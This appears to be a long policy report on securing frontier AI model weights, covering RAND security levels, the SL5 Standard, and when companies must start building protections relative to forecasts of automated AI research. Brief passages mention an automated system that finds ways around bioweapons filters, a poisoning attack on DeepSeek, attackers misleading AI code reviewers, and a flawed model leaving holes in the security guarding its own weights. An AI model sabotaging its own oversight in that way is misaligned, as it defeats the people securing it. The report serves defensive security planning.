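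The current policy has an earlier threshold for AI systems that could carry out serious sabotage, which may apply to models used heavily inside AI companies. At that threshold, it recommends measures such as compartmentalization, code review and monitoring, but no stronger protection against theft. Anthropic plans to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against theft, which don't aim to stop states. The policy doesn't recommend stronger protection based on research ability until models reach the threshold for automated research, when the recommended level rises to roughly SL4 in one step. A company would have to make that upgrade while its research was speeding up.

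An intermediate threshold could fill part of this gap. For example, once AI made research 25 percent faster, a company might have to meet SL3 in full, including protection against its own senior researchers, and begin limiting access to its most valuable insights. The 25 percent figure is arbitrary and such a small speed-up is hard to measure, so a test of specific research tasks might work better. An early threshold could also set when a company has to start preparing its protections instead of when they have to be ready. A company that reached it would order equipment, choose a site and begin vetting staff, and would not have to prove that the acceleration had begun before spending the money.

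## How long strong security takes to build, and how far the companies have got

Google recommends SL3 once AI substantially speeds up research, and Anthropic recommends roughly SL4. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. A Reuters summary in Daily Sabah attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

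OpenAI and Anthropic both replied in general terms, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and that companies and government had to protect the most powerful models together. Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply.

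Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes one named source, Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security. She said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* identifies Rosen as head of research at IAPS, the think tank that published *AI Integrity*. IAPS argues for stronger AI security, so Rosen is informed but not neutral.

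Anthropic's own statements support the rating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an appendix in which Anthropic confirms that its protections still do not cover sophisticated insiders, whom RAND's SL3 does cover, or nation-states that chain together several zero-days. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop these attackers. Anthropic lists ten controls that protect its weights, but it redacted caveats on six.

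In the same appendix, Anthropic gives three reasons why protecting weights is getting harder. It keeps adding computing sites from providers whose security varies. AI models improve faster than defences do, which helps attackers. And as Anthropic makes it harder to copy its models in other ways, such as distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

Much less evidence is available about other companies. Dean guessed in April 2025 that Google might already protect its best weights at SL3, because Google is a more established technology company. Nobody appears to have published a comparable rating for Meta or xAI. Anthropic's remark about frontier developers would cover both, but it is a competitor's opinion.

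Security has improved slowly. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3. Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, said Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen. By July 2025, OpenAI had installed fingerprint scanners, limited who could discuss sensitive projects and blocked unapproved internet connections, according to Wilkins in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. If Ladish's guess and the Financial Times report are about right, Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up by less than one level in almost three years, and the next two levels are harder to reach.

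### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what a company would have to start building first. The standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025. About 100 engineers and security specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators take part in its technical work. Contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though they do not necessarily endorse every requirement.

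The first draft has 43 controls in ten families. It covers only measures that a company must plan years ahead, which mostly concern buildings, hardware and staff. A company can install new software quickly, but it may have to rebuild a data centre to shield it properly. The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

The lead time therefore consists of years of preparation and then months of activation. If AI has doubled the pace of research by the time a company decides it needs SL5, a prepared company that needs only six months for activation will make one year's worth of normal progress before the protection works, while a company that still needs three years will make six years' worth.

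The standard adds to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US government's standards agency. The catalogue leaves some details for each organisation to decide. For example, one control requires two people to authorise certain actions but lets the organisation choose which actions. Thiergart and colleagues direct companies to apply this control above all to the protected weights and their encryption keys. They also require one of the two people authorising any operation on the weights to come from the most thoroughly vetted group.

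**Weight enclaves.** The company divides its disconnected network into two zones. Machines that need direct access to the weights are in a small inner zone, the weight enclave, which runs only code the company has tested and signed. AI agents run experiments in confined environments outside the enclave, where they can try new code without waiting for full human review. This removes much of the conflict between isolation and automated research.

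It does not help people who study the inside of a model, because they have to work in the enclave, where the standard bans interactive coding. If testing and signing a script took two hours, a researcher who now tries twenty small changes in an eight-hour day could try only four.

Each enclave must also fit inside one site, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. Any larger transfer has to be made on encrypted disks, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The paper suggests that some kinds of training might work with one exchange of updates a day. A large training run usually involves tens of thousands of updates, so the run would have to be designed very differently.

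**Shielded buildings.** The standard adapts the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that blocks sound and radio signals. The standard forbids windows unless safety codes require them, and people enter through two interlocking doors. Only staff in the highest vetting tier can enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. These rules also apply to remote offices where researchers connect to the network, so a company can't protect only its data centre and leave its headquarters as it is.

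**Protected chips.** The standard requires confidential computing that also withstands physical attacks, which commercial designs still do not aim to stop. Some of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor. An attacker might also leak the weights by combining operations that the company has approved individually. New chip features take years to develop, so AI companies have to ask for them while the manufacturer is still planning the design.

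**Screened data.** All outside data goes first to a physically separate area, where software checks it for attempts to poison or manipulate a model. People review at least a sample of what the software flags. This is meant to stop attacks like the one Pliny the Liberator used against DeepSeek, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that even the best current detection does not stop sophisticated attackers.

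They also do not settle whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, or whether any long-distance link between sites is safe from state attackers. The first draft has no measures designed specifically for misaligned AI systems. A company that met all 43 controls would still need many others to reach SL5.

### Anthropic's isolated environment

Anthropic has tested part of this approach. One of its "moonshot" security projects was to build a prototype of its main research workflows under extreme security, including a network with no outside connection. The project was due on 15 May 2026, but ten days before then Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September so that the people involved could work on its company-wide security effort instead.

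In the same update, Anthropic said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". It continued the project partly to get a firmer answer. Its doubt is consistent with the Task Force's target, since two years from that update is May 2028, near the start of the target period. But it suggests that SL5 could arrive later than Anthropic expects to need it.

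In October, Anthropic said it had broadly achieved the main parts of the goal. It had run real workloads in isolated prototypes to measure how much the isolation reduced productivity, and looked into which systems would take longest to change. It had listed the controls it needed and begun adding them to its live systems. It planned to run some trained models in isolated environments soon.

Anthropic prioritized other work over physical security to match the prototype. The prototype can therefore show whether researchers could work on an isolated network, but it does little to shorten the wait for a secure building. Anthropic's update also gives no figure for lost productivity, the figure other companies would most need.

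For its wider security effort, Anthropic has set a target of 1 July 2027 to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements that protect its weights and training. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the machines in them, because it is building more of its own sites. Owning a site removes the risk that a cloud provider's staff will copy the weights, but Anthropic then has to guard the building and vet the people in it. Anthropic thinks its models could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, several months before the July target.

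### One year or five

Estimates of how long SL5 would take range from about one year to five. Ladish, citing RAND's early work, said in 2024 that some of the necessary research might take as long as five years, or until early 2029. Nevo's essay for IFP describes a two-to-three-year national effort to develop the tools for SL5.

Dean gives the shortest estimate. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading American company raises the security of its weights from SL3 to SL5 in about 12 months, with top-priority help from the government. The company takes until 2028 to protect its algorithmic insights to the same level.

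Dean based several of the forecasts partly on anonymous polls of professionals at AI security workshops. There was strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Respondents also agreed that companies would probably need government help to reach SL5, and there was some consensus that this would take more than six months even with top-priority help. The polls support the claim that SL5 is difficult to reach, but they are weaker support for the specific figure of 12 months, because "more than six months" is also consistent with three years.

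By December 2026, some of Dean's assumptions had held up better than others:

| Assumption in April 2025 | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leading American companies reach SL3 during 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below SL3 |
| The American lead over China stays at about six months | Most recent estimates are between three and nine months |
| China begins merging its AI companies in mid-2026 | US agencies still listed six separate companies in September |
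| China steals the best American model in early 2027, and the US government steps in | Not yet due |

Dean also thought the main challenge in reaching SL3 was restricting the fast internet connections out of data centres. Anthropic has had egress limits since 2025, and the main gap it admits at this level is insiders. This fits better with Dean's separate explanation that companies were still at SL2 because of insiders.

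The 12-month estimate assumes that the government makes SL5 a top priority and that AI systems are by then better than people at cybersecurity. In that scenario, the government steps in only after it discovers the theft, so SL5 comes too late to protect the model that prompted the effort. If a comparable effort had started on the day of the Financial Times report, it would finish around December 2027. So far, the government has produced mainly plans and draft guidelines.

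### What AI labour can speed up

If AI systems can speed up AI research, they may also speed up security work. In October 2026, Anthropic reported on an automated system that looks for ways around the company's filters against biological weapons work, and compared it with outside testers it had offered rewards. On 24 combinations of a test question and a version of the filters, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and tied once. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the reward programme. This suggests that AI can greatly shorten some security testing, although part of the difference is probably time spent waiting for people to send in their attempts, and getting past a filter is different from breaking into a guarded network.

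AI could also rewrite insecure software. Nevo notes that a leading AI company's code can be billions of lines long, far too many for people to check by hand. In its August report, IFP suggests using AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of widely used code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common flaws.

The time needed for buildings, chips and vetting depends much less on the speed of thought. The next table gives a hypothetical example in which a company works on all four parts at once and AI makes some of the work on each part ten times as fast.

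| Part of the project | Time without AI | Share of the work that AI speeds up | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure software | 18 months | 80% | 5 months |
| Vetting staff | 12 months | 25% | 9 months |
| Shielded site | 24 months | 20% | 20 months |
| New chip features | 36 months | 40% | 23 months |

The software is ready more than a year sooner, but the project takes as long as its slowest part, so its length falls from 36 months to 23. If the company could make do with existing chips, the project's length would fall only from 24 months to 20, because the company would still have to wait for the site.

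AI could help more by reducing the number of people who need vetting. A company that could vet 50 people a month would need 40 months to vet the 2,000 employees who, in Dean's account, have access to important insights, but only two months to vet the 100 who remain when research is almost fully automated. A company can't yet rely on that reduction when AI first starts to accelerate research.

AI also makes attackers faster, and Nevo argues that they can use a new AI tool at once, whereas defenders often have to test it, get approval and coordinate with others. The company must also be able to trust the AI systems that build its defences. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code to mislead an AI reviewer, and a model with a hidden fault could leave a vulnerability in the software that protects its own weights.

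The companies should start with the physical work. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that security is simpler and cheaper to include when a data centre is built, and that some features can't be added later. This matters now because companies are building data centres at an unprecedented rate.

### Will companies accept SL5, and would it work?

The LessWrong participant had reason to doubt that any company would accept SL5's isolation and supplier rules. Rosen told the Financial Times that such measures would slow the improvement of models. Ladish guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's total budget, which would put a company at a serious disadvantage if its competitors did not pay for it too.

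Nevo adds that companies bear only part of the harm from poor security. If a foreign state planted a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, it would not reduce the company's profits in peacetime. A company could therefore have good business reasons to spend less on security than its country needs.

Supporters of SL5 reply that isolation costs a company less as its AI research becomes more automated. Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard mainly for a company approaching full automation. They expect such a company to get more of its value from research inside its own network and less from selling access to its models, so it would lose less by disconnecting. This argument is weaker at the onset, when the company may still need revenue from selling access to the same models to pay for chips.

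Companies also don't have to accept the daily restrictions now. They can build a shielded site and order suitable chips while their researchers keep working as before, then switch to SL5 if necessary. The preparation costs money but hardly slows research. However, a company in a close race might never choose to switch. OpenAI and Anthropic take the idea seriously enough to have helped with the standard, but neither has promised to adopt it.

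Another objection is that SL5 would fail anyway. The United States spent more than $50 billion developing the designs and technology for the F-35 fighter, and Chinese hackers still stole many of the plans. Ladish says they first broke into less secure contractors, then used that access to reach others. Experts told RAND that few state attacks become public, and leaked records from the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, support this.

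Ladish nevertheless considers the problem solvable, because it requires no new basic science. Top states can break into almost any target, but each attempt uses up scarce resources. Finding a zero-day can cost millions of dollars, and the attacker may be unable to use it again once a defender notices the attack. Better security can therefore make some attacks too expensive even if it can't stop them all. Raising the cost is less effective at protecting a model that speeds up AI research, because a state might pay almost any price to steal it.

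The F-35 theft shows that a very large budget doesn't protect a secret that many companies share, which is a better argument for strict supplier rules than for giving up on strong security. SL5 keeps the weights at a few sites and away from almost every supplier. A fighter programme with many contractors could not do that with its plans. Nobody has yet tested a complete SL5 site against an attack by a top state, so there is no direct evidence that it would work.

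### What only governments can supply

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* considers it likely that, without a change of course, companies will reach the thresholds for automated AI research before they reach SL5. Part of the reason is that companies can't build all of SL5 themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also expects them to need help from intelligence and security agencies, especially at the top of SL4 and at SL5.

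Governments can supply several things that companies can't easily buy:

- **Threat intelligence.** Agencies may know which states are targeting a company and how. Much of this information is classified, so some of the company's staff need clearances before they can see it.
- **Vetting.** A company can interview a candidate and check references, but it has no access to intelligence files. Employment law may also limit what it can ask. Nevo points to the rules for US nuclear plants as a precedent for an exception.
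- **Realistic attacks.** Nevo wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to test AI companies every three months, using zero-days, break-ins and insiders' passwords. Commercial testers don't have the same methods.
- **Hardware protection.** The US government has techniques to stop people from tampering with equipment, and has kept some of them from industry.
- **Secure sites.** Governments have long experience of guarding buildings against other states.

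IFP recommends that the US government write guidelines for companies on SL4 and SL5, then test them. CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards and testing, would write them with the NSA. Defence and intelligence agencies would then help build a prototype data centre in a government facility. The government could use it for its own sensitive work, and a company could move a model there in an emergency.

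RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) already provides a starting design for an SL5 site that runs trained models, with separate sections and one-way data links. According to IFP, RAND puts the cost at $37 million to $50 million for a small demonstration and $277 million to $345 million for a full commercial version. The full version would cost about one and a half times the estimate for training Gemini Ultra, so money alone should not prevent a prototype.

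Such a site would protect a finished model but could not train a new one from scratch. An AI research agent could run there and write code, but its large experiments would have to run elsewhere. Nevo thinks full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. They would belong to the government, and public-private partnerships would run them, as they do at the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

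Work on the guidelines has started at lower levels. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on CAISI's framework for data centre security. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* describes a NIST draft that analyses threats to AI data centres and is meant to inform later guidelines. Existing rules are a poor substitute. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most widely used ones were not designed for AI training. The US government also plans a joint AI security strategy, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*.

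Guidelines are voluntary. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". A requirement would reduce a careful American company's disadvantage against its American competitors, but not against companies abroad.

Government help also has risks. A government that holds the best models on its sites gains power over the companies and perhaps over its citizens. Its security can also fail. Chinese state hackers stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office. According to Ladish, people applying for a security clearance have to disclose their debts, relationships and foreign contacts, which is what a spy would want to know before recruiting or blackmailing them. If the government vetted AI researchers in the same way, it would need to protect their files as carefully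 as the model weights.

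## How forecasts of the onset should shape the plan

If a protection takes two years to build, a company has to start on it two years before the onset, so it has to guess when the onset will come. Published forecasts range from dates that have already passed to the 2030s, both because forecasters disagree and because they are dating different events.

### Onset, full automation and general AI

A security plan needs a date for the onset, but most forecasters predict the dates of later events. Some forecast full automation of AI research. Others forecast general AI, which could do nearly all the intellectual work people do in any field and might come even later.

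Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap combines two of these events. Anthropic finds it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its models could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, weapons and AI. Early 2027 is the earliest date Anthropic finds plausible, not its best guess, and the roadmap doesn't give a probability.

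Anthropic went further in an amended prospectus for its share sale, filed on 10 November 2026, saying it had met its threshold for a doubling of the pace of progress. It based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a day earlier Anthropic had said that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the threshold covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

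The onset may have come even earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking it had not. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reads METR's later study as showing that Anthropic has now crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in that study. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives two reasons for caution. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

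The most detailed new forecasts are for full automation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They all think it will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They reached this partly by extending several trends:

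- Recent growth in the models' research taste, extended in a straight line, gives July or September 2027.
- The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027.
- Staff's own reports of how much AI helps them give mid-2028.
- The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 today.

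These results rely heavily on Anthropic's data and on METR's reading of it, so they are not independent. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early.

Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but would be surprised if nothing close to it had arrived by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A company may set such a target earlier than it expects to succeed.

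The slower forecasts conflict with an early onset less than they seem to. IFP cites a simple METR model in which AI automates over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. That is close to full automation, so on the same trend the onset would come earlier, perhaps by years. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters gave an 18 percent chance that the next few years would compress six years of progress into two if AI systems outperform people on month-long research projects. They gave a lower chance without that condition. But this would triple the pace of progress, and the onset requires only a doubling.

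Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that general AI will arrive before 2028. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that some heads of frontier companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029.

| Forecaster | Event | Date or odds | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, review | Onset at Anthropic | Plausible by July 2026 | Anthropic's private figures reflect real progress |
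| Anthropic, prospectus | Onset at Anthropic | Threshold met, on expectation | Unpublished forecasts for future models |
| Anthropic, roadmap | Onset or full automation | Plausible as soon as early 2027 | Not stated |
| Lifland and colleagues | Full automation | Likely in 2027 | METR is about right, and nobody slows down |
| Mowshowitz | Full automation | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Nobody slows down |
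| OpenAI | An AI researcher | March 2028 | It is a target |
| Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, cited by IFP | Full automation | By 2028 | Not stated |
| METR, simple model | Over 99% of AI research tasks automated | By 2032 | Recent trends continue |
| Pilot study | Threefold pace | 18% | AI beats people at month-long projects |
| Lifland and colleagues | General AI | 35–65% before 2028 | As for full automation |
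| Some company heads | Human-level AI | 2026 to 2029 | Not stated |

Forecasters underestimated the present acceleration, and a company that relied on their forecasts would have started building its security measures too late. In August 2026, the most aggressive model forecast by Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer for November. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

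The onset may already have arrived for Anthropic. Forecasts still matter to developers that are further behind. They also matter to Anthropic, because a theft does more damage as AI research speeds up towards full automation. Security measures that come too late for the onset are therefore still worth having in place before full automation.

### The latest day to start

A company can work out its latest start from three figures:

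latest start = onset − lead time − margin for delay

The schedule includes a margin because projects often run late. Anthropic planned about six weeks for the first phase of its isolated research prototype, then extended that to about six months. It did finish its automated system for testing safeguards more than two months early, but that was a software project. A secure building also depends on permits and suppliers.

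With a margin of six months, the rule gives these dates:

| Onset | 12-month build | 24-month build | 36-month build |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | January 2026 | January 2025 | January 2024 |
| March 2028 | September 2026 | September 2025 | September 2024 |
| July 2030 | January 2029 | January 2028 | January 2027 |

A company that starts a 24-month build in January 2027 will finish in January 2029, so it has its six-month margin only if the onset comes in July 2029 or later.

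### A worked example with invented odds

The rule needs one date for the onset, but a forecast is a range of dates with odds. It is tempting to plan for the median, the date by which the onset is as likely as not to have come. The following example shows why this goes wrong. Suppose a company that has not yet reached the onset needs 24 months to build its protection, with no delays, and gives these odds, which are invented:

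- July 2027: 20 percent
- March 2028: 30 percent
- July 2030: 25 percent
- After 2032: 25 percent

If the company starts in January 2027, the protection is ready in January 2029. An onset in July 2027 would leave it unprotected for 18 months, and an onset in March 2028 for 10 months. With either later date, the protection would be ready in time. The expected time unprotected is:

0.2 × 18 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.6 months

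If it starts a year later, the protection is ready in January 2030:

0.2 × 30 + 0.3 × 22 = 12.6 months

The year's delay adds six months to the expected time unprotected because the onset has a 50 percent chance of coming before the protection is ready, and in that case each month of delay is one more month unprotected. Only the probabilities assigned to onset dates before completion affect the result. If the company moved the last 25 percent of its forecast from after 2032 to after 2050, the result would stay the same. If it moved 10 percentage points from March 2028 to July 2027, the chance of an onset by March 2028 would still be 50 percent, but the expected time unprotected would rise from 6.6 months to 7.4.

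The next table shows the expected number of months unprotected for different odds and completion dates. A company that starts in January 2027 finishes in January 2028 if the build takes 12 months, January 2029 if it takes 24, and January 2030 if it takes 36. Starting a year later moves each result one column to the right.

| Odds for the four dates, in order | Ready January 2028 | Ready January 2029 | Ready January 2030 | Ready January 2031 |
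|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 15%, 15% | 2.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 27.9 |
| 20%, 30%, 25%, 25% | 1.2 | 6.6 | 12.6 | 20.1 |
| 5%, 15%, 40%, 40% | 0.3 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 9.6 |

In the middle row, shortening the build from 24 months to 12 reduces expected exposure by 5.4 months. Even the most sceptical company, in the bottom row, doubles its expected exposure from 2.4 months to 4.8 if it starts a 24-month build a year late. It could reasonably decide that this increase is small enough to justify waiting.

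The average number of unprotected months doesn't show how long the worst case could last. In the original example, starting in January 2027 still leaves a 20 percent chance of 18 unprotected months, during which a company with a progress multiplier of 2 would make three years of normal progress. If the chance of theft is 2 percent in each unprotected month, the overall chance of theft is about 12 percent with a start in January 2027 and about 20 percent with a start a year later.

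### Anthropic's two dates

Anthropic's roadmap has a gap of this kind, because its July 2027 target for hardening its systems falls about six months after the earliest date it thought dramatic acceleration was plausible. Anthropic expects to have mostly accomplished several other goals by the time of the acceleration, including "eyes on everything" monitoring and the isolated research prototype, but it does not list the hardening effort among them.

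November's determination makes the gap longer. The July 2027 target falls nearly eight months after 10 November 2026 and eleven and a half months after 15 July 2026, the date by which METR finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. At twice the normal pace, the company would make 15 to 23 months of normal progress over those periods. Anthropic also does not claim that meeting the target would bring it to SL4, the level it recommends to the industry at this threshold.

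According to Zinner, Anthropic warned investors in its October prospectus that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred, and added a week later that this had already happened.

### What to start now and what to tie to warning signs

Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than a 2027 onset would allow, or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. A company can avoid both mistakes by sorting its measures by how long they take to put in place and what they would cost if the onset comes late.

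Some measures are worth taking whenever the onset comes. IFP recommends that governments prefer policies that cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research turns out to be harmless, and companies can apply the same test. Finding every copy of the weights, removing unneeded accounts, and fixing software flaws all pass it, because criminals and spies already attack AI companies. Anthropic, for example, has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

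Shielded sites, new chip features and staff vetting take too long to leave until the danger is clear, but a company doesn't have to pay for all of them at once. It can choose a site, get permits, finish the design and begin vetting early, then decide later whether to build. Suppose these early steps take 9 months of a 24-month project and cost a small part of the total, and a clear warning comes 6 months before the onset. A company that starts only then will be unprotected for 18 months after the onset. One that has already finished the early steps needs only 15 more months, so it will be unprotected for 9.

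Restrictions that slow research, such as disconnecting the network, can wait for a warning if the company has prepared them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that security measures respond to demonstrated capabilities. That approach works for a rule that a company can switch on within weeks, but not for a building, which takes longer to construct. The paper also acknowledges that many preparations may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines.

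Warnings may also leave a company little time to act. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assumed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. If both figures are right, a company that acted when AI made research 25 percent faster would have had less than six months before the speed-up reached 1.7. The SL5 Task Force allows about that long to activate a site that is already prepared. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that people and institutions may not respond any faster just because AI is progressing faster.

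A company would be safer watching for several signs and acting on any one of them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person four to eight hours rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October. A company could use that rate as one sign and decide in advance, for instance, to begin disconnecting its network when it passes 50 percent. The number would be arbitrary, but the company would have chosen it before it had a commercial reason to choose a higher one.

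### The case against spending early

Sceptics' best evidence comes from the same OpenAI figures. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the fast forecasts rely on tests with clear right answers, while real research is messier. Naam finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario and METR's trend would predict. OpenAI itself calls the benefit "jagged". Its agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those involving writing code to run finished models.

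This argument is stronger against full automation in 2027 than against an early onset. AI can double the pace of progress as an assistant, as METR's study of Anthropic suggests, while still failing at most long tasks on its own. But if Naam is right, progress from the onset to full automation could be slow, which would give a company more time to finish its strongest protections.

Forecasts can also change within months. In August 2026, the most bullish member of the AI Futures group put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 percent, and by November the whole group thought it likely in 2027. A forecast that can move by a year in three months can move back as quickly, perhaps when METR publishes its next estimate. One reason it might, given in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, is that a shortage of computing power could reduce the acceleration.

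A company that builds early therefore risks tying up its money for years, though this costs less than the building itself. RAND's highest estimate for a full commercial SL5 site is $345 million. At 10 percent interest, paying for it a year early costs about $35 million. In the worked example, starting a year earlier reduced the chance of theft by about 8 percentage points, so it would be worthwhile if a theft would cost more than roughly $400 million. This assumes that the site stops every theft, which it would not, but the damage from losing the best model after the onset could easily be many times $400 million. If the onset never comes, the company will have wasted much more than the interest.

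The SL5 Standard is a first draft, so a company that builds to it now may have to rebuild when the requirements change. That is a reason to start with the parts least likely to change. Walls, guards and distance from the street will probably be useful under any later standard, but a particular chip may not be.

The risk that security work lets rivals gain ground depends on what the money and staff would otherwise do. A company can pay for a building without slowing its research, but it has a limited number of engineers who can secure a training cluster, and they would often otherwise be improving the cluster. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

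### If the onset comes first

A company whose defences are late can still make its newest model harder to steal by limiting where it runs and who can use it. If each site with a copy had a 1 percent chance of a theft each month, the monthly chance of at least one theft would be about 10 percent with ten sites and about 2 percent with two. The company could keep the newest model at its two best-protected sites and give most staff and agents the previous one. Anthropic has begun something like this by setting up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets.

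A second option is to limit how the newest model is used. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic is testing a 14-day restriction on using each new model for work that makes AI more capable. Security and alignment work can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. Amodei announced these measures in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successors.

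These periods are long compared with Anthropic's pace. It finished training three internal models between July and October, about one every five or six weeks. If a model is the newest for 40 days, a 14-day wait takes up about a third of that time. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the company would have trained one or two newer models before it could use this one for research. The proposal covers only much more capable models, so it might not apply to each of these. A thief who stole the weights on the first day could use the model for research before its developer did, so the company has to lock the weights away during the wait as well as restrict what its staff do with them.

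The last resort is to slow down. Anthropic postponed the main training run (pre-training) of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and may extend the delay if its security and alignment work has not gone well enough by then. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay equals about a fifth of the time between November's determination and the July 2027 target. But it postpones only the next jump in ability, because Anthropic still has the models behind the present acceleration and smaller-scale research continues.

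### How long companies will slow down for

People inside the companies want more than this. The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anthropic says some of its senior leaders signed it. These tools would make it possible to slow down later, but the letter did not commit any company to doing so. IFP adds that the letter gave no specific justification for its claims and was general enough to cover many different policies.

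The companies' past actions are better evidence of what they will do. In spring 2026, Anthropic paused work on most new product features and moved some researchers from training models to security and safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had returned by early summer. After the security incidents of July, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. At OpenAI, recorded working time on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, partly through hiring.

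So companies will divert staff and accept delays of weeks, at least when they have just had an incident or expect a new danger. But they have not shown that they would stop for as long as it takes to build a secure site. If a company began a 24-month build at the onset and waited for it to finish, the delay would be about seventeen times as long as Anthropic's latest one.

Anthropic's financial commitments make a long pause less likely. The company has committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027, whether or not the company has a new model to sell. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's first prospectus that the company would slow down only if the whole industry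 did (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The delay announced in November shows that this conclusion was too strong for pauses of a few weeks, but it may still be right for longer ones.

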